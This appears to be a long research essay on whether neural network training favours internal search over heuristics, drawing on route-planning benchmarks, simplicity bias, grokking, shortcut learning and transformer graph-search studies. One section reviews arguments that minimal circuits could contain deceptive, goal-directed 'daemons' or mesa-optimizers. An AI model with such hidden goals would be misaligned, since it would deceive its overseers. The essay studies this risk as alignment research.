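Engineers who build route planners have measured the space and time that search and stored answers require. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) compares methods on a road map of Western Europe with 18 million junctions. The researchers timed how long each method took to find the length of the quickest route between two randomly chosen points.

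| Method | Storage (GiB) | Average time per question | Junctions examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm, a plain search outward from the start | 0.4 | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 million |
| Contraction hierarchies, a search with precomputed shortcuts | 0.4 | 110 microseconds | 280 |
| Hub labels, precomputed data for each junction | 18.8 | 0.56 microseconds | none |
| A table of every answer | 1,208,359 | 0.06 microseconds | none |

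The full table's speed is calculated from the time of a single memory access rather than measured, because the table would need more than a petabyte of memory. It would answer about 37 million times faster than plain search and take up about three million times as much space. These figures illustrate both the compression argument and Vendrov's objection, since the shortest program is also the slowest and the fastest is far too long.

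The two middle rows are more interesting because a network is unlikely to be at either extreme. Hub labels resemble heuristics that can be combined. The planner stores a label for each junction and answers a question by combining the labels for the start and the destination. Eighteen million labels cover 324 trillion ordered pairs and take about 64,000 times less space than the table, but 47 times as much as plain search. Contraction hierarchies keep the search but add shortcuts, which take five minutes to prepare. They are about 20,000 times faster than plain search and use roughly the same space. On a device with one gibibyte of memory and a millisecond per question, contraction hierarchies are the only one of the four methods that would work.

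The trade-off has persisted beyond those programs. *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (2026) describes label-based methods as much faster than search-based ones but requiring more space.

Preparation can also tie a planner to one goal. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* reports that when contraction hierarchies had to find the shortest route instead of the quickest, preparation on a 12-core server took 12 minutes instead of two, and each query took about eight times as long. Another method, Customizable Route Planning, splits preparation into a 12-minute stage that depends only on the map and a stage of about 0.37 seconds that adapts the planner to a new goal, such as avoiding motorways. Its queries take nearly the same time for the shortest route as for the quickest, but for the quickest it is about 15 times slower than contraction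 hierarchies. So knowledge of an environment can serve many goals, as johnswentworth expects, but a system tuned to one goal may run much faster. Training a network on a single goal would do little to select for the slower design.

Engineers designed these planners and could choose any mix of storage and running time. Gradient descent has a fixed amount of each, and it may be unable to find a design that a person could write down. Still, the measurements show that a system with limited time can use search if precomputed knowledge keeps the search small.

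### Can the fastest solution be a search?

If a penalty on running time reliably removed search, developers could use one to keep mesa-optimizers out of their systems. Theorists have studied this idea using Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates. A minimal circuit solves a problem with the fewest gates. Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018) asked whether such a circuit could contain a "daemon", a goal-directed process that makes good predictions only because doing so serves its own ends. He suspected not, because a daemon spends gates working out whether it should predict well, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict well. The 2019 paper went further with a conjecture, presented as speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

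Three months later, Evan Hubinger argued the other side in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He considers a set of tasks that each ask a circuit to classify an image according to some training data. Each task supplies its own examples, so a circuit that handles all of them has to cope with categories that nobody specified in advance. For a few tasks, the smallest circuit would probably be a lookup table. But the table grows with every task added, while a learning algorithm does roughly the same amount of work on each. Past some number of tasks, Hubinger argues, the smallest circuit will run a learning algorithm, searching for a good model and then applying it. He then shows how to join the tasks into one large task, whose minimal circuit must behave the same way.

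A commenter objected that hard-coding the right policies would be faster still. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write an image classifier directly, but the minimal circuit is by definition the best one that exists, whether or not anybody could find it. The commenter suggested that it could identify the task and then run the best policy for it, like the switch statement in the spacecraft example. Hubinger replied that the gates needed for a giant table count against it. He thought a table looked hopeless for finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped (convex) function, and would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent there. The commenter agreed about the table, but still expected the fastest solution to be a set of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly.

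Some convex (bowl-shaped) functions can be minimised with a direct formula, including the one used in ridge regression. No such formula covers every convex function, so Hubinger's case gets stronger as the set of functions gets broader. Another commenter noticed that Hubinger's formal proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. The proof shows how to turn a property of a circuit for many tasks into a property of a circuit for one task. It does not establish that the fastest solution to some set of tasks is a search, which remains a plausible premise. Vendrov rejects that premise for modern tasks and architectures.

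M. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) constructs a search method that, on large enough inputs, takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that provably solves the problem. This bound ignores an enormous fixed overhead. The method searches through all possible proofs to find programs that provably give the right answers, an idea that also appears in Hutter's *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*. Hutter also derives that the fastest program for a problem is among the shortest that provably solve it, so brevity and speed do not conflict in this idealised setting.

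They conflict again once we include the fixed overhead. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) quotes Hutter's formula, in which one term contains a factor of at least 40 × 2^*l*, where *l* is the length in bits of the program the method has to find. For a program of only 100 bits, that factor is about 5 × 10³¹. Chedid proposes a variation whose stated bound grows with the square of the proof's length instead. That would be far better, but a proof of 10,000 bits would still multiply the running time by a factor on the order of 100 million. Neither method could run in a few dozen steps, so we can infer little about a forward pass from the theorem.

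Vendrov's objection shows that one step in the argument fails. Even if search is the shortest program that answers the training questions, training may not produce it, because the network may not have time to run it. But this doesn't establish that training favors a collection of heuristics over search. Vendrov himself came to expect something like A* with learned heuristics, "despite their computational overhead", and johnswentworth never defended brute-force search. The answer depends mostly on how many steps a well-guided search needs for a given kind of question, and how many rules it would take to do equally well without search. Researchers can investigate this by examining trained networks, including ones that play chess or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

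### More time through written reasoning

The time limit applies to a single forward pass, and a model that writes out its reasoning can run thousands of passes. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a system able to save and recall information has more time to finish a computation, which weakens the implicit penalty on slow algorithms and so favours mesa-optimization. Their example was a recurrent network, and they did not discuss written reasoning, but text can play the same role for a transformer. At Vendrov's 50 steps per pass, 1,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to 50,000 sequential steps.

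Writing down subproblems also weakens the objection about repeated copies. The model uses the same weights for every token, so a routine stored once can run again on each subproblem. In the break-even count, *S* falls from 100,000 bits back to 20,000, plus whatever the model needs to keep track of its place in the text.

Text carries little information from one pass to the next, however. A result from the top layer can affect the next pass only through the token that the model chose, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A long search therefore has to record its candidates and their scores across many tokens. At ten tokens per position, the 810,000 positions of the four-move search would take 8.1 million tokens. If heuristics leave three options at each point, the last level has only 81 positions, which would take 810 tokens. Written reasoning gives the model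 room to search, but good heuristics are no less valuable. If developers also reward short answers, they bring back part of the time penalty that writing had removed.

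## Does gradient descent favour compact programs?

Suppose a network has room for either a search or many heuristics, and time to run either one. Gradient descent only reduces error, so it doesn't directly favour the shorter program. According to the usual volume argument, it still favours short programs indirectly, because they need fewer weights to have particular values. The other weights can vary freely, so more of the possible weight settings implement a short program, and training is more likely to find one of them.

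A small example shows how large the effect could be. In a network with 30 parameters, each either 0 or 1, a solution that fixes 10 of them leaves 20 free, so 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings implement it. A solution that fixes 20 leaves 10 free, so only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings implement it. The first solution has 1,024 times as many settings as the second, and each additional parameter a solution fixes halves the number of settings that implement it.

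This count compares only one solution of each kind, but many bundles of heuristics may fit the same training data. If 2,000 bundles each pin 20 parameters and no two share a setting, together they fill 2,048,000 settings. A random draw would then be almost twice as likely to find one of the bundles as a search that pins 10. Gradient descent also doesn't draw at random, so a large region of good settings can still be hard to reach.

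### Random networks and simple functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) estimated such volumes by drawing a small network's weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counting how often each function came up. The network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no output. Each function assigns yes or no to each of the 128 input combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. Some came up over and over, although ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice if all were equally likely. A curve that fits the counts well implies that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

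The common functions were simple. The researchers scored complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts how many new patterns a compression method finds as it reads through the list of outputs. Their theory puts a ceiling on the probability of a function *f*:

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

Here *K*(*f*) is the function's complexity, and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. If *a* is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the ceiling by a factor of 1,024, just as ten extra pinned parameters did in the count.

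In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened this bias to test whether it helps explain why trained networks do well on new data. They used a ten-layer network with the same seven inputs and a tanh activation function, and weakened the bias by widening the spread of starting weights, which makes complex functions more common in such networks. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. The network with the weaker bias made far more errors than the one with the stronger bias on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones.

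The bias has to be strong because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. If each one's probability falls as 2^(−*K*), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−*K*/2), then adding 20 bits of complexity gives about a million times as many functions, each only 1,024 times less likely, so the network is 1,024 times more likely to compute a function at the more complex level. Whether many bundles of heuristics are together more likely than one compact search likewise depends on how many bundles there are and how much less likely each one is.

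These results depend on gradient descent finding each function about as often as random sampling would. Valle Pérez and colleagues presented this as an informal assumption. Mingard and colleagues cite a later comparison across many data sets and network designs that found it roughly correct, and they confirmed it on their own small network. They found the same pattern in image classifiers, where a wider spread of starting weights led to more errors. But they think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds. A strong bias towards simplicity can also be a drawback, because the strongly biased network usually settled on a function simpler than the target, which is one way to end up with a shortcut.

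### A simple function is not the same as a short program

The argument for search holds only if training favours short programs. The Lempel-Ziv measure is based on patterns in a function's outputs, but a short program can produce outputs with no visible pattern. The table gives four functions, each with 20 yes-or-no inputs and so about a million possible input combinations.

| Function | Pattern in the outputs | Shortest description |
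|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first input | Half a million "no"s, then half a million "yes"es | A few words |
| Say whether the number of "yes" inputs is odd (parity) | Regular, but changing any one input changes the output | One line |
| Give the first bit of the inputs' SHA-256 hash | None known | A short program |
| Random labels | None | About a million bits |

Like the hash function, a search often has a short program but outputs with little pattern. The rules of chess and a procedure for looking ahead fit in a short program, but the best move can change completely if one pawn is a square further forward. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. Their framework excludes systems that mostly produce outputs like the digits of π, because a practical complexity measure would wrongly rate those outputs as highly complex. They also expect neural networks to be unable to predict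 a good random-number generator, however short its program. A bias towards patterned outputs could therefore work against search on questions whose answers have little pattern.

Another limitation is that the experiments group together all weight settings that give the same outputs. A table and a search that agree on every input count as one function, so the experiments can't show which one a network contains. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlates with the length of its shortest logical expression, which is closer to a measure of program length. But logical expressions have no loops, so an expression for a search would have to include every repeated step separately.

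The tasks were also too small for search to save any space. With seven yes-or-no inputs, the full table of answers takes 128 bits, while the 300-byte maze solver from the earlier example takes 2,400 bits. The table only becomes longer than that solver at 12 inputs, when it takes 4,096 bits. The experiments are good evidence that networks favour some kind of simplicity, but they couldn't have detected a preference for search.

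### What simplicity means for a transformer

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that choosing a measure of complexity means choosing a description language. No language can give every predictor a short description, since at most 2^*k* predictors can have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer. Whether training favours search therefore depends on which language best matches training's biases, and on how long the description of a search is in that language.

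*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews several answers for transformers. One is that they favour functions with low sensitivity, whose output rarely changes when one part of the input changes. Work from 2024 suggests that this is because sensitive functions correspond to sharp solutions, where small changes to the weights make performance much worse. Sharp solutions occupy little volume in weight space. Parity is as sensitive as a function can be, so this preference disfavours it even though a one-line program can compute it.

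According to the same review, a 2023 study of length generalization, which is success on inputs longer than any in training, showed that transformers learn the shortest RASP program that fits the training data. RASP is a language in which each operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. This finding is closer to what the argument needs because it is evidence for a preference among programs, not just among functions. However, RASP has no open-ended loops, so a search that repeats a step 40 times has to be written with 40 copies of that step and loses much of its advantage in length.

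Loops change the result. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied transformers that apply the same block of layers again and again, for as long as a problem requires, and whose weights can take only a limited set of values. For these networks, the smallest total size of weights that can compute a function *f* approaches

*K*(*f*) / log₂ *K*(*f*)

as *K*(*f*) grows, where *K*(*f*) is now the length of the shortest program for the function. (The total is a sum of powers of the weights, in units of the smallest step between allowed values.) The logarithm appears because the position of each non-zero weight also stores information. If the formula held exactly at these sizes, a 20,000-bit program would need a total of about 1,400 and a 200,000-bit program about 11,400. Developers commonly train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the theorem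 links a standard training method to program length.

The theorem describes the best possible weights, which gradient descent may never find. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that some training objectives for transformers reward short descriptions almost ideally, but warns that these objectives may also be hard to optimise. Musat also took a preliminary look at random weights, and the usual ways of drawing them appear unlikely to favour short programs as strongly as the ideal would. The theorem therefore supports weight decay as a pressure towards short programs more than it supports the argument from volume.

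It also applies only when running time is unlimited, which it isn't within an ordinary transformer's forward pass. Written reasoning relaxes that limit, so if weight decay does favour search, the effect should be stronger in a model that reasons at length before answering.

### Grokking and efficient circuits

Researchers can sometimes watch training replace one solution with another. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Long after it gets all the training examples right, it begins to get new ones right too. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition between a memorising circuit and a general one.

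Their main task was addition that wraps around at 113, as hours do on a clock, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. It has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Earlier researchers had worked out the general circuit that a one-layer transformer learns for it. The network represents each number as an angle, combines the two angles to get the angle of the sum, and gives each possible answer *c* a score

sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

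using a few whole-number frequencies *k*. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, and some are much smaller at the wrong ones.

Training pushes on both circuits in two opposing ways. Larger scores for the right answer reduce the error, so gradient descent tends to increase the weights, while weight decay shrinks them. The total that training minimises is

error + (α/2) × (size of the weights)²,

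where α sets the strength of the decay. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. The memorising circuit forms first because it is quicker to learn. Once the general circuit appears, training can lower the total by strengthening it and weakening the other. In one run, the network had memorised its training set by step 200, its error on new questions started to fall at step 3,500, and it answered them well by step 6,000.

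A memorising circuit has to store something for almost every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. The general circuit already handles new examples, so it should be more efficient above some critical dataset size, much like search above its break-even number of tasks. Varma and colleagues checked this by training networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. As the training set grew, those networks needed larger weights to reach a given score, while networks with only the general circuit did not.

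The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported, which the researchers named ungrokking. They took networks that had learned the addition task perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on the other questions fell almost to zero. As the theory predicted, this critical size did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The researchers saw similar collapses on many other tasks. They also trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and at least six ended with middling accuracy, apparently with the two circuits in balance.

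This is stronger evidence for a preference among programs than the experiments with random weights, because both circuits answer the training questions correctly and training still replaces one with the other. But researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay's. They also call the concept of a critical size oversimplified, and the size depends on a network's history. Networks that had already generalised fell to about 70 percent accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while one trained from scratch reached that level with about 2,000.

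*Complexity Dynamics of Learning Systems* (DeMoss, 2025) measured compactness more directly than earlier work, by removing the detail in the weights that a network could do without and compressing the rest. On similar arithmetic tasks, the compressed size rose as networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without any penalty on complexity stayed complex and never generalised. The compressed size barely changed during training when the unneeded detail was left in, so the finding depends on how one decides which detail matters.

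Grokking doesn't provide the comparison most relevant to search, which is between search and heuristics. The general circuit for addition is compact, but like the ridge regression formula, it applies a fixed rule and can't be given a new goal. It competes with pure memorisation, which fails on everything new, whereas a good collection of heuristics works on many new questions. Varma and colleagues say that their explanation relies on there being no circuits between memorisation and the general solution, and that realistic tasks such as language modelling involve many kinds of circuit with different speeds and efficiencies. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports competition between two algorithms, which is closer to competition between heuristics and search.

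### Can small steps build a search?

Gradient descent might not produce a search even if a search is the most efficient solution. It strengthens a component only if a small increase in that component reduces the total loss, but the four parts of a search (proposing options, predicting their results, scoring them and choosing the best) depend on one another. For example, a scorer is useless without options to score.

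Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* measure how well the four parts work, from 0 to 1, and suppose the benefit of the search is their product. The slope of the benefit with respect to *a* is then *b* × *c* × *d*. If every part is at 0.1, this slope is 0.001, while a heuristic that helps directly might have a slope of 1 and so start growing a thousand times as fast. If every part is at 0.5, the slope for the search rises to 0.125. If two parts are at 0, changing any one part alone has no effect.

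Varma and colleagues used the same device in a simplified simulation of grokking. They made each circuit's strength the product of two numbers, and chose starting values that made the initial push on the general circuit 200 times weaker than the push on the memorising one. The general circuit barely grew before about step 2,500, then took over. When they made it less efficient than the memorising circuit, it never grew. A slow start can therefore delay a better solution without preventing it, provided some pressure towards it remains. Heuristics that remove most of the error first reduce that pressure, and weight decay may then provide much of what remains.

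In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of algorithms inside transformers that were still learning them. They trained the transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, finding shortest paths, and breadth-first search, which visits the points of a network in order of their distance from a starting point. On several tasks the error barely fell over a wide range of training budgets and then dropped suddenly. Unlike in grokking, the transformers saw each example only once, and before the drop they did badly on both training and test questions.

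The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read intermediate results from the networks' internal activity. For addition, they looked for the carried digits, and for breadth-first search, the queue of points still to be visited. The probes could partly read both before the error dropped. They call such results quiet features, and suggest that the tasks are all-or-nothing, so learning some of the parts barely improves the answers until the network has learned the rest.

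The researchers erased these features and measured the error again to test whether the networks used them. For comparison, they also erased random directions in the networks' activity.

| Task and feature | Error, nothing erased | Feature erased | Random direction erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search (11 points), queue | 0.0011 | 0.128 | 0.0046 |
| Addition (16 bits), carried digit | 0.00000000075 | 0.031 | 0.00000000078 |
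| Largest-sum stretch of a list (64 numbers), whether the previous number is negative | 0.0046 | 0.014 | 0.0063 |

Erasing the queue multiplied the error by more than 100. Erasing one feature of 16-bit addition made no difference, but most of the others mattered. The networks in the table could already do their tasks, as their low starting errors show. The test therefore shows that finished networks rely on these features, but not what the features did earlier in training.

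These results weaken the objection that gradient descent can't build an algorithm whose parts help only when combined. They don't refute it, because each part may have helped slightly on its own. On breadth-first search, the error fell gradually before it fell steeply. The training data also listed the order of visits one point at a time, which gave the network a worked example to imitate. A network trained only on final answers gets much less help. The task was also to visit every point, so there was no goal to choose or change. Finding a shortest path to a given destination is closer to retargetable search, but the researchers did not probe the network for the parts of that algorithm.

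In their experiments, networks that had to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum showed no plateau on lists of eight numbers, but did on longer lists. Longer additions also needed more training before the error dropped. Harder questions may therefore make a search more valuable but also harder to learn from scratch. Training on easy questions first, or alongside the hard ones, could help if the same parts serve both, since a scorer learned on short problems would then be available for long ones.

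## Do harder questions remove the shortcuts?

A bias towards simple solutions favours search only if no simpler solution fits the training questions, and often one does. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Standard tests come from the same source as the training data, so they contain the same incidental patterns.

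In their worked example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify them by location. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the stars were larger than the moons. A person would go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours shape over location.

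More data of the same kind doesn't remove a shortcut, because cows stand on grass in most of a million photographs just as they do in most of a thousand. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from several hospitals but much worse on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

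### When the simplest cue wins

The simplicity bias that might favour search can also favour a shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested this with images that each combined a handwritten digit and a photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the digits were much easier to tell apart.

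Four standard image classifiers reached 100 percent accuracy using only the digits. Randomly swapping the photographs barely changed their outputs, while swapping the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The classifiers could have learned from the photographs, since one of the four reached 95.4 percent when trained on them alone.

Shah and colleagues also built artificial data sets in which each feature was a number, and measured a feature's complexity by how many cuts it took to separate the two classes. A simple feature needed one cut, while a complex one needed several because the classes alternated in bands along the number line. Networks relied entirely on one simple feature even when 249 complex ones predicted the class equally well.

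In another data set, the simple feature could give at most 95 percent accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100 percent. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95 percent of new examples right. They got 98 to nearly 100 percent of their training examples right, which suggests they memorised many of the exceptions instead of switching to a better feature.

These data sets are partly artificial because researchers had no rigorous general definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Real questions rarely separate an easy cue from a hard one so cleanly. But the experiments show that a network can learn a worse solution even when it is capable of learning a better one.

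### What harder questions are supposed to do

Defenders of the argument for search can reply that the training questions were too easy. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from their artificial data, the same networks learned the complex features and reached 100 percent accuracy. Each shortcut works on only some questions, so a harder or more varied set should make the shortcuts fail one after another until only the real procedure still works.

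For this to work, the new questions have to break the shortcut, and a question can be harder without doing so. The stars and moons show the difference:

| Change to the training pictures | Location rule | White-pixel rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pictures of the same kind | Works | Works | Works |
| Ragged outlines | Works | Works | Works, but harder to learn |
| Random positions | Fails | Works | Works |
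| Random positions and sizes | Fails | Fails | Works |

Ragged outlines make the intended task harder but leave both shortcuts intact, so they probably make a network more likely to use the shortcuts. Random positions remove the location cue completely, though they don't make a star any harder to recognise. Examples where a shortcut fails must also be common enough to stop networks from relying on it. In the experiment with the unreliable feature, the networks used the simple cue even though it gave no information about one training example in ten.

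### Why cues in logic puzzles are hard to remove

Stars and moons have only a few obvious cues. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for cues in logic puzzles, where one might expect only reasoning to work. Each puzzle gives some facts about a person ("Alice is clever"), some rules ("if clever and careful, then sad") and a statement to check. The answer is "true" if the statement follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. The adjectives' meanings don't matter, and a puzzle needs at most six steps of reasoning.

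The researchers trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on puzzles from two generators. The "rules first" generator drew facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements followed. The "answers first" generator decided which statements should be true and then drew facts and rules to match. Either could produce any permitted puzzle, though not equally often. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by number of reasoning steps.

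| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

A network that had learned to reason would do equally well on both kinds of puzzle. Lack of capacity can't explain the gap, because BERT solved every puzzle when the researchers set its weights by hand. Training on both kinds together didn't help much. The resulting network scored 95.6 percent on six-step puzzles from the mixture but only 55.2 percent on six-step puzzles from a slightly altered "answers first" generator.

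One cue was the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a new statement provable but never makes a provable one unprovable, so puzzles with more rules tend to have more true answers. In the "rules first" set, the answer was "true" for about half of the puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7 percent of those with 80. This correlation follows from logic, so any ordinary way of generating puzzles will produce a similar one.

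Zhang and colleagues removed most of this cue by discarding puzzles until "true" and "false" were equally common at each number of rules, up to 80. Training on the balanced set raised accuracy on six-step "answers first" puzzles from 57.3 to 68.1 percent. But they had to generate ten times as many puzzles to get a training set of the same size.

Removing several cues at once costs much more. If a fraction *p* of the puzzles with some feature have the answer "true", balancing them means keeping all the false ones and an equal number of true ones. That leaves a fraction 2(1 − *p*) of the original puzzles, so one has to generate

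1 / (2(1 − *p*))

times as many. Among puzzles with 15 facts, about 91 percent of answers were true, which requires about 5.5 times as many puzzles. Among those that also had a certain average number of conditions per rule, 97.5 percent were true, which requires 20 times as many. If the puzzles also had exactly 58 rules, 99.1 percent were true and the multiplier was 55.6. Each added cue makes the answer more predictable and the exceptions rarer. There are also countless possible cues, and many would not occur to a researcher.

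*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) points out that data-quality filters miss examples that teach shortcuts, because these examples usually have correct labels.

### Graph search with the cues removed

Designers can also build questions without the cues. Saparov and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, using a problem closely related to the logic puzzles. Each question contained a graph (a set of points joined by one-way links), a start and a goal. The network had to name the next point on a path to the goal. If the points are statements and the links are "if... then" rules, this is equivalent to finding the next step of a simple proof.

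One measure of difficulty is lookahead, roughly the number of steps a solver has to look ahead to know which first move is right. Simple random graphs usually have a lookahead of one or two, and higher values are exponentially rarer. Even an enormous data set of such graphs can therefore contain almost no questions that need much search.

To build a "balanced" graph, the researchers chose a lookahead, say eight, and laid a path of eight links from start to goal. They then added other branches from the start that were at least as long, so branch length wouldn't reveal the answer. The start was still the only point with no incoming link, and every other point had exactly one. To remove this cue, they added a chain of links into the start and extra points with varying numbers of links. Finally, they shuffled the points' labels.

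The experiments used small six-layer transformers trained on up to 883 million examples, with new ones generated throughout training. The network trained only on simple random graphs did badly at higher lookaheads, including some that appeared occasionally in its training data. The one trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on every kind of graph tested. A network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing higher.

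The researchers then worked out what the successful networks were doing. The network's internal representation of each point records which other points can be reached from it. Each layer merges these records. If point 1's record contains point 3, and point 3's contains point 5, the next layer can add point 5 to point 1's record. The distance covered can double with each layer, from one link to two, then four, then eight. To check this, they altered individual connections inside the networks and parts of the input to see which ones affected the answer. They found an unbroken chain of merges from start to goal in almost all the examples they examined, and did not find the algorithm in an untrained network.

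This is good evidence that removing cues can produce a general procedure. The procedure is retargetable within its domain, since each question supplies its own goal. It is less clearly a search under the narrow definition, because the network computes what is reachable from every point at once and doesn't score alternative plans. The experiment can't show whether a network would use one procedure for several domains, because it only used graphs.

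The share of eight-layer networks that learned the task within a fixed amount of training fell almost to zero as the graphs grew, even with 14 random starting points for each size. Making the networks larger didn't help reliably. On graphs with up to 31 points, larger networks got stuck at the same mediocre level sooner, but showed no clear advantage in getting past it. Too few layers can't be the whole explanation, because if each layer doubled the distance searched, eight layers would cover 256 links, and no path in a 31-point graph has more than 30.

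Written steps helped only partly. In one version, the network was given the points that a depth-first search had visited so far and had to predict the next one. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end, then backs up and tries another. Three layers were now enough for every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation. A second version split each step in two, first choosing a visited point with unexplored links and then following one of those links, but learning still became harder with larger graphs.

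Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training would not be enough to teach future transformers to search. But their networks were tiny, and they acknowledged that much larger models, or training that starts with easier questions, might do better.

### A parallel solution can be correct

A network that doesn't work through a long problem step by step may still have solved it properly. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied automata, simple machines that move between a limited number of states as they read a sequence of inputs. One example is a light switch that starts off and flips whenever the input is 1. You can find its final state after 100 inputs by updating it 100 times, or by adding up the 1s all at once and checking whether the total is odd. A single transformer layer can do the latter.

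Many automata have no trick as simple as counting, but all of them allow a parallel solution. A network can work out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring inputs, then of each pair of pairs, and so on, instead of following the state one input at a time. For 100 inputs, this takes seven rounds instead of 100 steps. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any automaton this way, with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length if the network is wide enough.

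They call these solutions shortcuts too, but in a different sense from Geirhos and colleagues. A complete parallel solution relies on no accidental feature of the data and gives the right answer for every sequence up to its maximum length. The graph networks' merging procedure is a shortcut in the same sense, since it covers a long path in a few layers instead of following it link by link. A network can therefore answer a long question without learning a long serial procedure.

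Parallel solutions can still fail on inputs that training rarely covers. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata with random sequences of 100 inputs, and the best of 20 runs got more than 99 percent right on each. On the switch task, accuracy fell on longer sequences and on sequences with unusual numbers of 1s. Fewer than one in a billion random sequences of 100 contain more than 80 1s, so a network that counts them would almost certainly never learn whether 85 is odd. Transformers that were made to write down intermediate states and favour recent ones learned the step-by-step method and kept perfect accuracy on both kinds of sequence.

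Failure on unfamiliar questions therefore has at least two possible causes. A network may have learned an accidental cue, as BERT did, or a valid method with gaps. Training on more varied counts would fix the gaps in the switch task, but it wouldn't necessarily teach the network to work step by step.

### Tests on newer models

BERT and the small graph networks are a poor guide to what recent language models can do. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, tested models that write out their reasoning on similar graph questions. On the hard portion of an older benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini found a correct path 99 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 96 percent. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, which did not have the same training in reasoning, scored 75 and 79 percent.

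But the benchmark counted a question as hard if its graph had many points, and its graphs had so many links that the average lookahead was at most about 1.8. The researchers therefore generated new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800, and the reasoning models' accuracy dropped abruptly once the questions became complex enough. Accuracy also fell on long chains, where every point has only one way forward and there is nothing to search for, so some of the failures must come from losing track over many steps. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have released several generations since, so the points where accuracy dropped are weak evidence of current limits.

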